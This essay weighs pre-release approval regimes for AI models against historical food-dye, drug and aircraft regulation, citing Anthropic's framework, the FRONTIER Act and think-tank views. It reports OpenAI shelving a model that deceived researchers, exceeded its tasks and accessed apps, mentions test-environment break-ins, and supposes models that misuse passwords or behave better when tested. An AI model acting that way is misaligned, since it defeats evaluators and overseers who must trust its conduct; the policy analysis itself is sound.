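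The accompanying plan, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. One of its options for enforcement is review by a government agency. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But developers would not need the agency's approval before releasing a model, whereas every new type of airliner has to be certified first.

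The two leading American developers have moved in opposite directions. Altman supported licensing in 2023, but the Institute for Security and Technology reports that under the plan OpenAI published in June 2026, an evaluator could not stop a release. The institute adds that most of the machinery the plan needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that AI models should have to pass a safety review before they are released to the public. The reviewer could be CAISI, the government's AI testing body. CAISI could more easily use classified information, but a president could interfere with it, and its budget is only $15 million, which Sexton wants raised to at least $100 million.

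The alternative is to license private auditors, which might be quicker and less exposed to political pressure. But the developers they audit would pay them, so they might approve too much. Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act, which uses such auditors, does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

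The bill also counts a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the model need not be safe in itself. The FDA balances risks and benefits for drugs in much the same way, but the Delaney Clause forbids such balancing for food colours that cause cancer.

### One model under three kinds of law

A hypothetical general-purpose model has three faults. It gives useful advice on making a biological weapon. It uses a password without permission in 2% of situations where doing so would help with its task. In very long conversations, it sometimes persuades anxious people to stop taking their medicine. Nobody has thought to test for the third fault.

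A law modelled on the 1906 ban on chrome yellow would forbid anyone to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it would not require the developer to test for this. Once the model was on sale, a prosecutor who could reproduce the advice would not have to show that anyone had used it. But by then a terrorist might have saved a copy. The ban would not cover the other two faults, much as Congress did not include Martius yellow among the substances it named.

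Under a voluntary system like that of 1907, the developer could ask a government laboratory to certify the model. Suppose the laboratory checks for weapons advice and runs 100 independent tests with passwords. It would find the weapons fault, but if the password fault appears in 2% of tests, the laboratory would have a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of missing it. Some banks might insist on a certified model, just as food manufacturers bought certified dye to avoid trouble. A developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply and sell to less careful customers.

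If the law followed the 1960 rules on colours, the developer would have to prove the model safe for each proposed use. The regulator might demand evidence that the model misuses passwords less than 0.1% of the time. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A model with a 2% failure rate would have almost no chance of passing, unless it detected the tests and behaved better in them. The tests would probably still miss the bad medical advice, because the regulator would not know to check for it. The FDA's early tests missed the harm from Orange No. 1 in a similar way.

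| | Ban on named harms | Voluntary certification | Proof of safety by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice | Illegal, but officials may find it only after release | Found if the developer applies | Found before release |
| Misuse of passwords | Missed unless the law names it | Probably found if the developer applies | Very probably found before release |
| Bad medical advice | Missed | Probably missed | Probably missed at first, but the regulator can later withdraw approval |
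| Harmless uses | Available at once | Available at once | Wait for approval |
| Use inside the company | Missed if the ban covers only release | Missed | Missed if the law covers only release |

The third regime catches the most problems, but it delays translation and programming, which the model does well. A regulator could shorten the delay by approving those uses first, provided the developer could reliably restrict the model to them.

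### The cost of delay

People who use drug approval as a warning often cite beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. According to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Experts cited in the essay believe delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay attributes tens of thousands of deaths per decade to FDA delays in general.

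These figures are too rough to treat as a measured death toll. The essay does not name the experts, and thousands of deaths a year would alone add up to tens of thousands in a decade, leaving few to attribute to all the other delayed drugs. The ten-year wait was also not a complete ban, because American doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. Some patients with high blood pressure could therefore have taken propranolol before 1978.

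The argument does not depend on the exact number. Officials get blamed when a drug they approved hurts someone, but rarely when a patient dies waiting for a good one. Critics call these unnoticed deaths the "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious, and delaying a general-purpose model could hold up work in medicine, science and security at once.

Approval before release would delay new AI models. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a finished drug application, according to *Certified Safe*. *Out of Control* compares the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but those years include the company's own research and trials. A review as long as the FDA's would still use up at least 40% of a model's useful life, so the plan tries to save time by having the agency and the developer agree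 on the final tests during training.

Delaying a model also does less harm than delaying the first treatment for a disease, because people can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the improvement is worth $1 billion a month and a review takes three months, so the delay costs $3 billion. If one model in 100 would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage, a review that caught half the dangerous models would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage for each model reviewed. A review that caught only a fifth of them would prevent $2 billion and would not be worth the delay. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are.

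Legislators can limit the delay in other ways. An AI law could set a deadline like the 60 days that the 1938 Act gave officials to object to a new drug, although an overworked agency might then let dangerous models through. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure early access to a new model, so they could use it to fix security flaws before attackers got the model.

Amodei shares some of the critics' view of the FDA. In the same essay where he calls for AI models to need approval before release, he also calls for faster drug approval, because AI may soon produce more good drugs than regulators can handle. These positions are consistent if new drugs are becoming more predictable while AI models are becoming more dangerous. But one of the best-known supporters of approval for AI models still expects the FDA's drug approval process to do harm without reform.

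### Politics, speech and capture

The Cato Institute fears that any agency with power over AI releases would use it to punish companies the government dislikes. The agency would be especially tempted to do so because AI models produce words and images. Cato also expects regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control their regulator. Out of Control adds a constitutional objection. It argues that because AI models generate speech, requiring approval before release looks like prior restraint. Prior restraint means stopping speech before it occurs, and American courts seldom allow it.

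Yet Cato considers the unwritten system of 2026 even worse, because under a formal process officials would at least have to give technical reasons, and companies could appeal. Cato wants Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and limits, but not to create an FDA for AI. Despite their different politics, Cato and Third Way agree that officials should not invent the rules case by case, though they disagree about whether a model should need permission.

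Anthropic's framework includes several protections against political abuse. Congress could let the agency act only for reasons listed in the law, make it treat equally capable models alike, and require it to go to court to block a release. These protections would make it harder to punish a company over an unrelated dispute, but it would still be possible because officials would judge which evaluators were qualified, and a president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

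Limiting the law to a few severe dangers also helps answer the objection that requiring approval would restrict speech. Testing whether a model breaks into computers mainly concerns conduct, whereas a review of its political opinions would be very hard to defend. Instructions for making a weapon fall between the two, since they are dangerous but consist of words. A court would probably have to decide how far a regulator could go.

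One worry about capture is that approval protects large companies because small ones cannot afford it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The company does have an interest, but its framework would exempt most start-ups. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

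Such thresholds may not work for long. *Certified Safe* mentions that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that about two years later a model with 7 billion outperformed it. As small models improve, legislators will have to choose between leaving some dangerous ones unregulated and extending the rules to small companies.

The other part is companies' influence over the people who check their products. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt its 737 MAX from a requirement about crew alerts, and during certification it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Volkswagen deceived another regulator by fitting 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, until an employee disobeyed orders and told officials. An AI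 model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it.

Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. A common industry fund could pay them. This would remove an obvious reason for leniency, but evaluators might still hope for jobs at the companies they examine, so the framework also suggests a waiting period before they could take such jobs.

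Boeing's case shows that approval can fail badly when a regulator trusts a company too much. But it is a poor argument for leaving the decision to the company, since Boeing hid the problem.

### OpenAI's own gate

AI companies already hold back some models without a law requiring it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

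This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product because of its own tests. But the decision came two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. We do not know what the company would have decided without a recent incident, or with a competitor about to overtake it.

An approval law would probably not have changed the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI stopped the model anyway. It would matter more for a model that a company wanted to release despite doubtful results. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged whether the model had passed, and it could lower the standard for the next model. Under an approval law, someone outside the company would see the evidence and judge whether the model had passed. The law would also apply to developers that are less careful than OpenAI.

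A legal duty might make companies less willing to look for problems, since a bad result could block a product's release. Fixed minimum tests would reduce this risk. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would also help, because a missing test would then count against the developer. Even so, a company's own staff often think of the most useful tests, and a regulator cannot require a test it has not thought of.

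### Risk before release

OpenAI's decision was about the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and most approval laws would also apply at release. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, which a law on release would not cover, just as the 1906 Act did not cover chrome yellow in a confectioner's workroom.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count. The bill would still require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and Sexton reports that the emergency power to suspend a model extends to models still in development. Anthropic's framework relies mainly on risk reports, which would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the public ones. Neither would require a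 developer to get permission before its staff began using a new model.

*Certified Safe* goes much further and would require the first approval before training begins. The developer would have to predict how capable the model will be at several points during training, and protect it accordingly. The agency would also check whether the data centre was secure enough. If a model was already as good as the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the agency could order a pause. Developers would have a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too much would mean paying for unnecessary precautions and predicting too little would risk a stoppage.

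Approval before release depends on developers being able to predict what a model will do, which they often cannot. It is also difficult to enforce. *Certified Safe* argues that officials could detect a large secret training run fairly easily, because it needs so many chips and so much money. But the paper describes secret use of a finished model as a deep problem, since a company could run the model for its own purposes without telling anyone.

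For now, approving the places where developers train and test models may be easier than approving the models themselves. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether somebody is watching the runs, and whether staff can shut them down, without having to predict everything a model might do. Faulty isolation from the internet contributed to the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records. An inspection could have caught that mistake before the tests began, although it would not make a dangerous model safe.
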